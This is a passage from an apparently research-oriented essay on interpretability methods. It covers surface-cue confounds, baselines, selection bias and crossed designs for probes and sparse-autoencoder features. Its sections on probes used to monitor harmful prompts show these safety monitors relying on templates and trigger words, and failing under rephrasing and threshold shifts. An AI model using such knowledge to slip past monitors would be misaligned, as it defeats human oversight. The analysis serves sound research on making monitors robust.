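| Reasoning section properly closed | 100% | 83% | about 0.59 |
| Median length | 1,211 words | 453 words | 0.60 |

(The first two AUCs follow from the percentages.)

The three cues together reached an AUC of 0.70, and a classifier given only the words reached 0.83. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution was complete, not how good its reasoning was. Completeness is clearly a confound, but these results don't show that it explains most of the separation. The AUC of 0.70 has a spread of ±0.20, and the word classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed digits and the words that mark a finished answer, so the groups also differed in other vocabulary. They also did not test whether the features respond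 to the boxes. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no feature that separated the groups, which suggests that their own SAE fitted peculiarities of the 2,000 solutions.

The source of a text is harder to count because every dataset has patterns of phrasing that nobody has listed, and a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the concept. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) checks for this in classifiers for malicious prompts with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report that those classifiers scored 8 to 16 AUC points lower (on a scale of 100) than in ordinary testing. They add that SAE features tied to particular datasets did not account for the loss, so detecting that a classifier depends on its sources is easier than finding out how.

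Ranking the words a component responds to most can reveal cues that nobody thought to list. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes for different kinds of harm, with ten harmful prompts for each. The top ten words for the "employment scams" probe included "culprit" and "website", but also "say", "top" and "stopped". The probes for weapons and for data theft both gave high scores to "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The probes' accuracy averaged 0.90 on the original data and 0.60 to 0.65 on new datasets, depending on which activations they read.

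### Four baselines

#### A word-count classifier

A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training prompts. For a new prompt it adds up, word by word,

log P(word | harmful) − log P(word | harmless),

and labels the prompt harmful if the total passes a threshold. "How to make a bomb" gets most of its score from "bomb", and would get the same score with its words in any order. If this classifier does as well as a probe, the data give no reason to think that the probe reads more than words.

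A weak text classifier makes the probe look better than it is, so it is worth trying several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared text classifiers with probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words ("kill a person", "kill a Python process"). A classifier using only prompt length reached an AUC of 0.508, one using single words reached 0.679, and one using sequences of three to five characters reached 0.728. Probes on four models reached 0.878 to 0.931.

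Even a margin of this size doesn't show that the probes use information from whole requests, because they could outperform the text classifier on vocabulary alone. A text classifier trained on 450 prompts has no information about words missing from those prompts, while a probe uses vectors from a language model trained on much more text, in which "assassinate" and "murder" may already have similar vectors.

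#### A probe on the embedding or the first layer

A probe on the embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer has run, tests this possibility. Each embedding depends on its token and not on the words around it. If a linear probe with weights *w* reads the average embedding of a text, its score is

*w* · (1/T) Σ e(x_t) = (1/T) Σ *w* · e(x_t),

where T is the number of tokens and e(x_t) is the embedding of token t. Every token contributes a fixed amount, whatever its context. The probe is therefore a word-count classifier that has the model's own knowledge of which words are alike. If a probe on layer 20 does no better, there is no evidence that it reads anything the later layers have worked out.

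Researchers often use the first layer instead, where attention has had one chance to combine tokens. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for harmful prompts on three models and found that first-layer probes classified 94% to 98% of familiar prompts correctly, compared with more than 99% for last-layer probes. The probes read only the last token of each prompt. If "first layer" means the embedding, a prompt's final word or punctuation mark was almost enough to identify its dataset, and if it means the output of the first block, one block of processing was almost enough.

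#### A control task with arbitrary labels

A flexible probe may succeed by learning the task itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task that they could solve only by memorising. The real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they drew a random tag C(v) for every word v in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared:

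f_control(x_1, …, x_T) = (C(x_1), …, C(x_T)).

They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task. They call this difference "selectivity", but it is unrelated to a component's selectivity for a concept, so "control gap" is a clearer name.

| Probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model | Parts of speech | Control task | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
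| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The two first-layer probes perform equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised almost any labels. The linear probe did slightly worse on the second layer, but its control gap was larger there. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have a small advantage because each word's identity is easier to access there.

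*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the gap between real and control scores is misleading. A method that reads the tags out by prompting scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its real score. This made it the least selective method tested, although it was the most selective according to the paper's other results.

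A bigger limitation for surface cues is that a control task tests how much a probe can memorise, not which property it detects. A linear probe that responds to the layout of exam questions could have a large control gap, because it can learn layout easily but not random labels.

The method is more useful when the true labels are shuffled among examples that share a surface cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed by reading a state's position. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which leaves only position to learn from. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another. One could likewise shuffle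 the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among prompts that share a template. If all prompts with the same template had the same label, shuffling would change nothing, and the zero gap between the real probe and the control would reveal the confound.

#### An untrained network

The last baseline repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls an fMRI demonstration that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish, turns this into a significance test. The researcher computes a score T for the real network and for B randomised ones, and then

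p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 99 random networks matches the real one, p is 0.01.

SAE features often do poorly in such comparisons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated it. The scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

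A network with random weights still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find features for individual tokens, and these are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, the features' interpretability scores fell to about chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. A feature that responds to a single token can therefore get a high interpretability score, and the spread is a better guide to whether a feature represents more than that.

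Trained networks have single-word features too. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features where one word fills at least 60% of the top 20 activating tokens and the second-highest activation is at most 70% of the highest. In GPT-2, they found 364 such features for whole words, 91% of them in the first layer. The total rose to 4,227 when they also counted fragments of words. A test of concept representation should reject features like these, so they are useful for checking the test.

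In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. But the closest match came from a version whose decoder vectors could still move, provided each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With a completely fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general, which seems right.

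The claim that a feature represents a concept has little support if the feature fails to beat an untrained network. Beating one is still weak evidence, because a network can also learn to detect surface cues such as the word "wait" or a multiple-choice layout, and a detector of this kind could beat all 99 random networks.

### Probes for harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues combined several of these checks in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations at each prompt's last token. Then they tested it on several other kinds of prompts.

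| Test prompts | Correct label | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the training datasets | Both | Over 98% |
| Dolly, a new harmless dataset | Harmless | 79% to 95% |
| HarmBench, a new harmful dataset | Harmful | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench, a new harmful dataset | Harmful | 0.4% to 43% |
| Harmful prompts made harmless, same template | Harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The same harmless prompts, rephrased | Harmless | 83% to 100% |
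| XSTest prompts with alarming words | Harmless | 20% to 60% |

Naive Bayes classifiers on word counts scored 0.84 to 1.00 on the familiar data, mostly above 0.95. GPT-4o made a harmless version of each prompt by replacing the dangerous parts and keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these versions harmful, but labelled most of them harmless after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words rather than harm.

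The paper predicts in one sentence that a probe that detected harm would score *lower* on the harmless versions. That would be true only if "harmful" were still the correct answer. But the paper's account of the rephrased prompts makes sense only if the correct answer is "harmless", as it is in the table.

### Weighing the inference

The word-count result is the weakest part of the argument. Two classifiers can both label 97% of prompts correctly while using different cues, because the cues agree on familiar data. Naive Bayes also did not always match the probe's accuracy. Where it scored 0.84, it made at least eight times as many errors as the probe. The templated harmless prompts are better evidence because their phrasing and meaning suggest different labels.

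These prompts show that the probes relied heavily on phrasing, but the training data gave them little reason to do otherwise. In training, the harmful template never came with a harmless request, so "has this template" and "asks for harm" fitted the examples equally well. The result discredits these probes and their training sets. It leaves open whether the models represent harm in some way that better training data would let a probe find. (A training set with every combination of template and harm, a crossed design, would remove the ambiguity.)

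Wang and colleagues think the models understand harm. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. But the prompts came from the original datasets, where phrasing and harm are correlated, so this test has the same confound as the probes' training data. Schwarz provides better evidence, because probes trained on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic recovered the distinction in the three models tested. However, the legitimate requests may share words of their own, such as "authorised" or "analyse", which the probes could be detecting instead.

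Another problem with the low accuracies on new datasets is that they depend on the probe's threshold. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above that threshold. Suppose the harmful training prompts score around 2, HarmBench prompts around −1 and harmless prompts around −3. With a threshold of 0, accuracy on HarmBench is 0%, even though the probe scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one. For one probe on the larger Gemma model, 0% of HarmBench prompts and about 10% of harmless Dolly prompts scored above the threshold, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.90.

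In practice, thresholds shift between datasets. Schwarz's probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of the matched pairs in the main test. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Choosing new thresholds still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%, so the threshold was only part of the problem. Tsatsos found a shift in the opposite direction, where a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of those in another dataset.

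The improvement after rephrasing is also ambiguous. All the rephrased prompts were harmless, so a probe that labels everything outside the familiar template as harmless would score 100%. The improvement is consistent with the probes detecting a template, but only a test on rephrased harmful prompts could show whether the probes had also learned anything about harm.

### Sturdier probes

A later paper, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), tries to make such probes less dependent on single cues, because one technical term can set off a monitor for chemical or biological weapons. Its probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and judges a conversation by its eight highest windows. A training penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless conversations. With false alarms fixed at 1%, the probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations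 than strong earlier probes. However, the windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise the scores of 16 of them, and the rule alone doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. A style that runs through the whole conversation could also satisfy the rule.

David and Fomin add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message, and apply the probe there. In leave-one-dataset-out tests across 13 benchmarks, this raised AUC by up to about 4 points. For Llama, the gain was 3.6 points when the instruction asked for the labels "A" and "B" and 3.8 points when it asked for "malicious" and "benign", so it did not depend on naming harm. David and Fomin say they are not claiming that the probe detects harmfulness.

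Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where a classifier cannot use alarming words to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and then tested them on OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors. The probes had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 across four models, compared with 0.640 for the best text classifier, so their advantage nearly disappeared in one model. They flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of prompts that only sound harmful. Training on better-matched prompts had made the probes useful, but they still responded partly to how dangerous a request sounds.

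## Choosing the component and scoring it on fresh data

Bryan and colleagues had to measure their chosen voxels in separate scans because a voxel can rank highly partly by luck. Interpretability researchers often choose from many more candidates, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. An SAE may have 16,384 features, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons.

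### Ranking the candidates

The simplest ranking compares a component's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. This favours components whose activations are large and variable in general, so researchers usually divide the difference by the spread:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation on texts with the concept, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those on texts without it. Cohen's d is almost the same measure, and equals d′ when the two sets are the same size. AUC uses only the order of the activations, so a few extreme values affect it less. For bell-shaped activations with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92.

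Ma and colleagues combined these measures to find candidate reasoning features. They required a Cohen's d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a low p value after correcting for the number of features, then kept the top 100. When they ranked the features by AUC, the selected ones averaged only 0.667, so a typical candidate scored higher on a reasoning text than on an ordinary one about two times in three.

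A trained probe uses many components together. Researchers often add an L1 penalty on the total size of the probe's weights, which leaves most of them at exactly zero. The components with non-zero weights become the candidates. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a combined procedure that keeps the 16 to 256 SAE features with the largest standardised differences, fits such probes to them, and ranks each feature by its median position across the fits.

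The choice of ranking limits what a search can find. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, point out that ranking neurons by their linear correlation with a number will miss any neuron that peaks at a middle value. They also searched for neurons specific to Chinese or English by switching off the top-ranked neurons and measuring how much worse the model predicted each language. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on prediction error, the Chinese neurons were specific in all 17 models, but the English neurons were specific in only five. They also ranked neurons by activity in nine of the models, and found specific neurons in seven of the nine for each language. A researcher who had ranked neurons only by estimated effect might have concluded that models rarely have neurons specific to English.

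### The best of 16,384 useless features

Suppose none of an SAE's 16,384 features carries any information about deception. A researcher runs 50 deceptive and 50 honest texts through the model and computes d′ for every feature. Each true d′ is 0, but the measured values vary around it with a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2. The highest of 16,384 such values is usually about four standard errors above zero, which gives a d′ of about 0.8, a large effect by a common convention.

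| Texts in each set | Typical d′ of the best feature | The same feature on equally many fresh texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 0, give or take 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0, give or take 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0, give or take 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0, give or take 0.06 |

(These values assume independent, bell-shaped activations. Real SAE features are correlated and mostly zero, so theirs would differ somewhat.)

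If the researcher tests the winning feature on the same 100 texts used to choose it, the p value will be below 0.0001. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this kind of error with a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Across 300 film-review sentences, some directions in its activations still correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05.

A correction for multiple tests removes most such false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. At the 1% level, a feature in the example would need a d′ of about 1.1, and the best useless feature would almost certainly score lower. Less strict corrections limit the expected share of false positives among the selected features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of 24,576 features in GPT-2, uses a strict correction because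 a person then reads the label of every significant feature, and a false positive with a plausible label is easy to believe.

The correction does not stop the effect size from being overestimated. A feature with a true d′ of 0.8 passes the threshold of 1.1 only if noise adds at least 0.3 to its measured d′, so every such feature that passes looks better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In simulations of randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and noisy and the candidates are nearly tied. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and scoring it on another brings the bias close to zero but leaves less data for each step. This is usually a minor problem with language models, because a researcher can often write or collect more texts.

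### Double dipping in brain imaging

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how badly selection can distort test results. It defined "double dipping", or circular analysis, as selecting and testing on the same data when the selection can bias the test. Its main example used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select every voxel in one region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, but the selection had already used both sets. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, and it did just as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

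The even-numbered runs were not fresh data, because they had already been used in choosing the voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without the test data, the results changed.

| Data | What the classifier had to identify | Voxels chosen on all runs | Voxels chosen without the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Kind of object | Over 90% | About 75% |
| Brain scans | Task | Over 90% | Chance (50%) |
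| Random numbers | Either | Over 90% | Chance (50%) |

Circular selection had created the result for the task and exaggerated the result for the kind of object, which was real.

Using strict statistics to select the region did not prevent the problem. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. They found a significant difference in 20 of 100 repetitions, when about five would be expected from a valid test. This happened because voxels were more likely to pass the first comparison if noise had raised their measured activity in A.

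They also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57, and 20 more gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's claim may not depend on the distorted result and some distortions are small.

Their remedy is to split the data, or to select by a measure that cannot favour the result. For example, a researcher might select features by the sum of their average activity on two sets of texts, then test the difference between the averages. This can fail if the sets differ in size. With 1,000 chat messages and 50 exam questions, the exam average is much noisier, so a high sum is more often due to chance on the exam questions than on the chat messages. The selected features will then seem to respond more strongly to exam questions.

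### Single neurons on fresh texts

Wu and colleagues apply the same rule to language models and score every neuron on texts that were not used to choose it. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for single concepts had a d′ of about 6 on the texts used to choose them and about 2 on fresh texts. For several concepts, the score on fresh texts fell below a baseline from pseudo-concepts, which are arbitrary stand-ins for real concepts.

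If the activations follow bell curves and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, a d′ of 6 means about one error in 740 texts, and a d′ of 2 means about one in six. A neuron with a d′ of 2 is clearly selective, but it would make a poor monitor. The paper understates the drop by calling it a rough halving.

Testing on fresh texts from the same source corrects for luck but not for surface cues such as "wait", so some texts should come from other templates, authors or models. *VFUSE* (2026) made a similar check on a probe that uses SAE features from a protein-design model to recognise proteins involved in virulence. The probe's AUC was 0.877 when the test proteins were a random sample and 0.817 when the training data contained none of their close relatives. The second figure has a spread of ±0.10, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

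Statistical methods for selecting features have the same limit. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested whether 512 very active SAE features in a small model were linked to the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the labels. A feature passes if a probe trained on both gives it clearly more weight than its knockoff. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed. This does not establish either of Enkhbayar's conclusions, that these features "genuinely encode" sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. A feature that detects the word "terrible" has a real statistical link to bad reviews and should pass, and a feature that carries sentiment can fail because other features carry the same information.

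### When another run picks different components

A probe can do well on fresh data even though its choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons are enough to detect when a model is making up an answer. They trained L1 probes on all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B. The probes kept four to ten neurons for each of three question sets and reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.97 on held-out questions.

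However, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with some neuron that the probe had not selected. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 probe tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can decide which. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probes on resampled data, the selected sets overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69 on average (1 would mean identical sets). At most a quarter of the neurons selected by the L1 probe also ranked at the top in a probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons. The results support the claim that the model's activity predicts made-up answers, but they don't show that the information is located in these particular neurons.

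Ranking by importance can be even less stable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs twice on the same models and ranked the features by how much damage removing them did. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause was a single direction that accounted for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. Each SAE rebuilt this direction from different features. After Delisle and Tan handled it separately, the two runs shared between 73% and 99.5% of the top features in the affected models, up from between 4% and 39.5%. It is therefore worth checking that a second SAE contains an important feature before labelling it.

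### Why the strongest examples mislead

A component's label is often based on very few texts. For instance, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a labelling pipeline that ranks a feature's examples by their highest activation and keeps up to 12. These examples show what activates the feature most strongly in one collection of texts, but it may respond to different things elsewhere.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example of a neuron that a researcher could have labeled confidently from any one of three datasets, but differently each time. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated this BERT neuron asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

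Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set held a neuron's top ten sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in the activations, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron is special. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each dataset.

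Sampling a component's whole activation range gives a fuller picture of what it responds to. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) divided the range of a GPT-2 sentiment direction's activations on web text into 20 equal bins, drew 20 tokens from each and had GPT-4 label them. Negative words dominated one end and positive words the other, while most words in the wide middle were neutral. The label "sentiment" fits the extremes, but a moderate activation is weak evidence of sentiment.

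Another way to test a label is to use it to predict activations on new inputs. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes such a test for SAE features in vision models. A judge model sees an explanation of a feature and two new images, then predicts which image activates the feature more. The test uses 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and vision model, and compares explanations made from a feature's strongest examples alone with explanations that also use its weakest examples. Including examples that don't activate the feature should help to narrow its label, but the weakest examples are unlikely to include look-alikes. For a deception feature, look-alikes might be fiction about liars, sincere mistakes and honest texts that contain the word "lie".

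### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a label fits a component. Precision is the share of activating texts that have the concept, and recall is the share of texts with the concept that activate the component. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 texts contains 200 deceptive ones, and a component is active on 100 texts, 90 of them deceptive. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. A researcher who reads only its top examples would see almost only deceptive texts and would not learn that the component misses more than half of the deceptive texts in the corpus.

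Precision also depends on how common the concept is. A feature that is active on 90% of deceptive texts and 1% of honest ones has a precision of about 99% if half of the test texts are deceptive. If one in 1,000 is deceptive, as might be true of real traffic, the same feature has a precision of about 8%. A balanced test set can therefore make a label look far more precise than it would be in use.

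*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses measures of both kinds for image features. "Purity" is the share of a feature's top image patches that have the same label, so it measures precision at the highest activations. Average precision summarises precision at every threshold as recall rises, so a feature that misses many cases scores lower. The method picks the best of many features for each class, so that feature's score should also come from fresh images.

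### Which tokens to read

A component produces one activation per token, so a researcher who wants one score per text has to combine them. Taking the maximum tends to give longer texts higher scores. The benchmark questions mentioned earlier had a median length of roughly 62 tokens and the chat messages 28. A feature that is active at random on one token in 100 would be active somewhere in 46% of 62-token texts and 25% of 28-token texts. That difference gives an AUC of 0.61 and a d′ of 0.47, enough to meet both minimum effect sizes set by Ma and colleagues. Testing on fresh texts would not expose the problem, because new benchmark questions would also be longer than new chat messages.

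Averaging over tokens has the opposite problem. A feature that is active on a single token averages a tenth as much in a 200-token text as in a 20-token one, so a real signal can disappear in long texts. Reading only the last token avoids both problems but makes the result depend on how the text ends. It is safest to compare texts of matched length, or equal-length windows cut from them, and to report whether the result holds under more than one way of combining tokens.

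### Commas that carry meaning

Many features are most active on punctuation. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) includes several examples, with labels that mention "sentence-final periods" or "sentence/clause boundaries". Such labels may be correct, but a feature that is active on a comma may not be detecting commas, because a model can represent the meaning of a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it.

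Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token in a model classifying film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. It still lost 36% when they removed the direction only at commas. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have carried sentiment information there from the words before them.

Later work suggests that models differ in this. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts. They then replaced the activation at the full stop after one fact, such as "Dave is nice", with the activation at the full stop after another, such as "Ben is purple". If the full stop stores the fact, the model should now answer as though its input had included "Ben is purple". In a DeepSeek model, swapping at layer 4 raised the share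 of such answers from about 20% to about 60%. The effect in GPT-2 was also largest at layer 4, but in Gemma it was negligible. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowers accuracy, particularly on long texts. This is weaker evidence about where models store meaning, because deletion also makes the text unlike what the model usually processes.

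A researcher can test a feature that is active on commas by keeping the comma and changing the clause before it. These models process text from left to right, so nothing after the comma can affect the activation there.

| Text, read at the punctuation mark | If the component detects commas | If it carries sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "The film was superb, and we stayed." | high | positive |
| "The film was dreadful, and we stayed." | high | negative |
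| "The film was not dreadful, and we stayed." | high | more positive than the line above |
| "The film was superb; we stayed." | low | positive |

The line with "not dreadful" tests for a third possibility, that the model has copied the word "dreadful" to the comma without its meaning in context. Tigges and colleagues tried 27 similar negated phrases, such as "You never fail", though they measured the activation at the negated word. The sentiment activation changed sign between GPT-2's first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of the phrases, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction. It mostly reflected the word itself in the early layers and the word's meaning in the sentence in the later ones.

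### Comparing whole patterns of activity

Researchers can avoid choosing a component by comparing whole patterns of activity. Neuroscientists often do this with representational similarity analysis (RSA). They present the same stimuli to two systems, such as a brain and a neural network. For each system, they make a table of the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. Because RSA compares only distances, the systems can have different numbers of neurons or even be measured in different ways.

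A high score does not show that the two systems respond to the same properties. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built two simple systems that process objects as points in a plane. In one, the similarity of two objects x and y depends on the distance between them, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). In the other, it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin, x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖). For a set of birds and bicycles, objects that were far apart also lay at wide angles, so the two systems had a high RSA score. For a set of dogs and airplanes, distance and angle no longer went together, and the score was low. (The points (1, 1) and (4, 4), for instance, are far apart but lie at the same angle.)

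Dujmović and colleagues call the misleadingly high score a mimic effect, and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect. They found the same problems with recordings from human and monkey visual cortex. They argue that such confounds are likely in practice because commonly used picture sets have a hierarchy of categories that very different systems can reflect.

The same can happen with prompts. Suppose a researcher records a model's activity on templated exam questions and free-form chat messages, then compares it with an ideal table in which two texts are similar if both are tests or neither is. A table based on layout would be identical to the ideal one, so a model that responds only to layout would match it perfectly. If the researcher adds equal numbers of templated requests that are not tests and free-form questions that are, the correlation between the two tables falls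 from 1 to about 0, and the model's activity can match one table without matching the other.

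## Varying the concept and the surface independently

A collection of exam questions and chat messages lacks two of the four combinations of concept and surface form, namely ordinary requests in exam format and tests that look like chat messages. Adding them gives a crossed design, like the one Bryan and colleagues used with faces and scenes that had many or few right angles. A simpler method, matching, makes two sets alike in one cue, such as tests and requests that both look like chat messages. But matching doesn't measure the cue's own effect, and it covers only the format the researcher chose.

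Call a component's average response A for tests in exam format, B for requests in exam format, C for tests in chat format and D for requests in chat format. A crossed design gives three estimates:

effect of the concept = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

effect of the cue = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

effect of the combination = (A − B) − (C − D)

The interaction, or effect of the combination, is how much more the concept matters in exam format than in chat format. Three hypothetical components show why all four averages are needed.

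| What the component detects | A | B | C | D | Concept | Cue | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exam format | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tests, but only in exam format | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The usual comparison of A with D gives a difference of 10 for all three components. Comparing C with D, which match on chat format, identifies the component that detects tests and gives 0 for the other two.

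### Animals and objects of the same shape

Some areas of the visual cortex respond more to animals, and others to inanimate objects. Animals tend to be rounder than tools and to have different textures, so shape or texture could explain these preferences.

Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, chose 16 kinds of object in four sets. Each set had two animals and two inanimate objects of roughly the same shape, so a snake was matched with a rope and a ladybug with a computer mouse. They used a separate localizer with ordinary, unmatched pictures to find the areas that prefer animals or inanimate objects, then measured how those areas responded to the matched pictures in 17 participants. The areas kept their preferences, and six of the eight animal-object pairs showed the effect individually. The ladybug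 and mouse narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and the snail and bun showed no difference (p = 0.83). Proklova and colleagues suggest that this is because people often see snail shells without the snail, though they proposed this after seeing the result.

Matching shapes by eye is subjective, so they also measured how alike the pictures looked. Other participants had to find one picture among 15 copies of another. This takes longer when the two look alike, so 1 divided by the search time measures how different they look. By this measure, the animals in a set looked no more like each other than like the set's inanimate objects. Proklova and colleagues then modelled how much the brain's activity patterns differed between every two kinds of object:

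difference in activity = b₁ × difference in appearance + b₂ × difference in category + error,

where the difference in category is 0 for two animals or two inanimate objects and 1 for one of each. In parts of the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, b₂ was above zero, and it stayed there when they replaced overall appearance with separate measures of outline and texture. This category effect was significant in 33% of the voxels in the animal areas on the underside of the brain, but in only 2% of those in the areas that prefer inanimate objects. For the latter, the evidence comes almost entirely from the matched averages.

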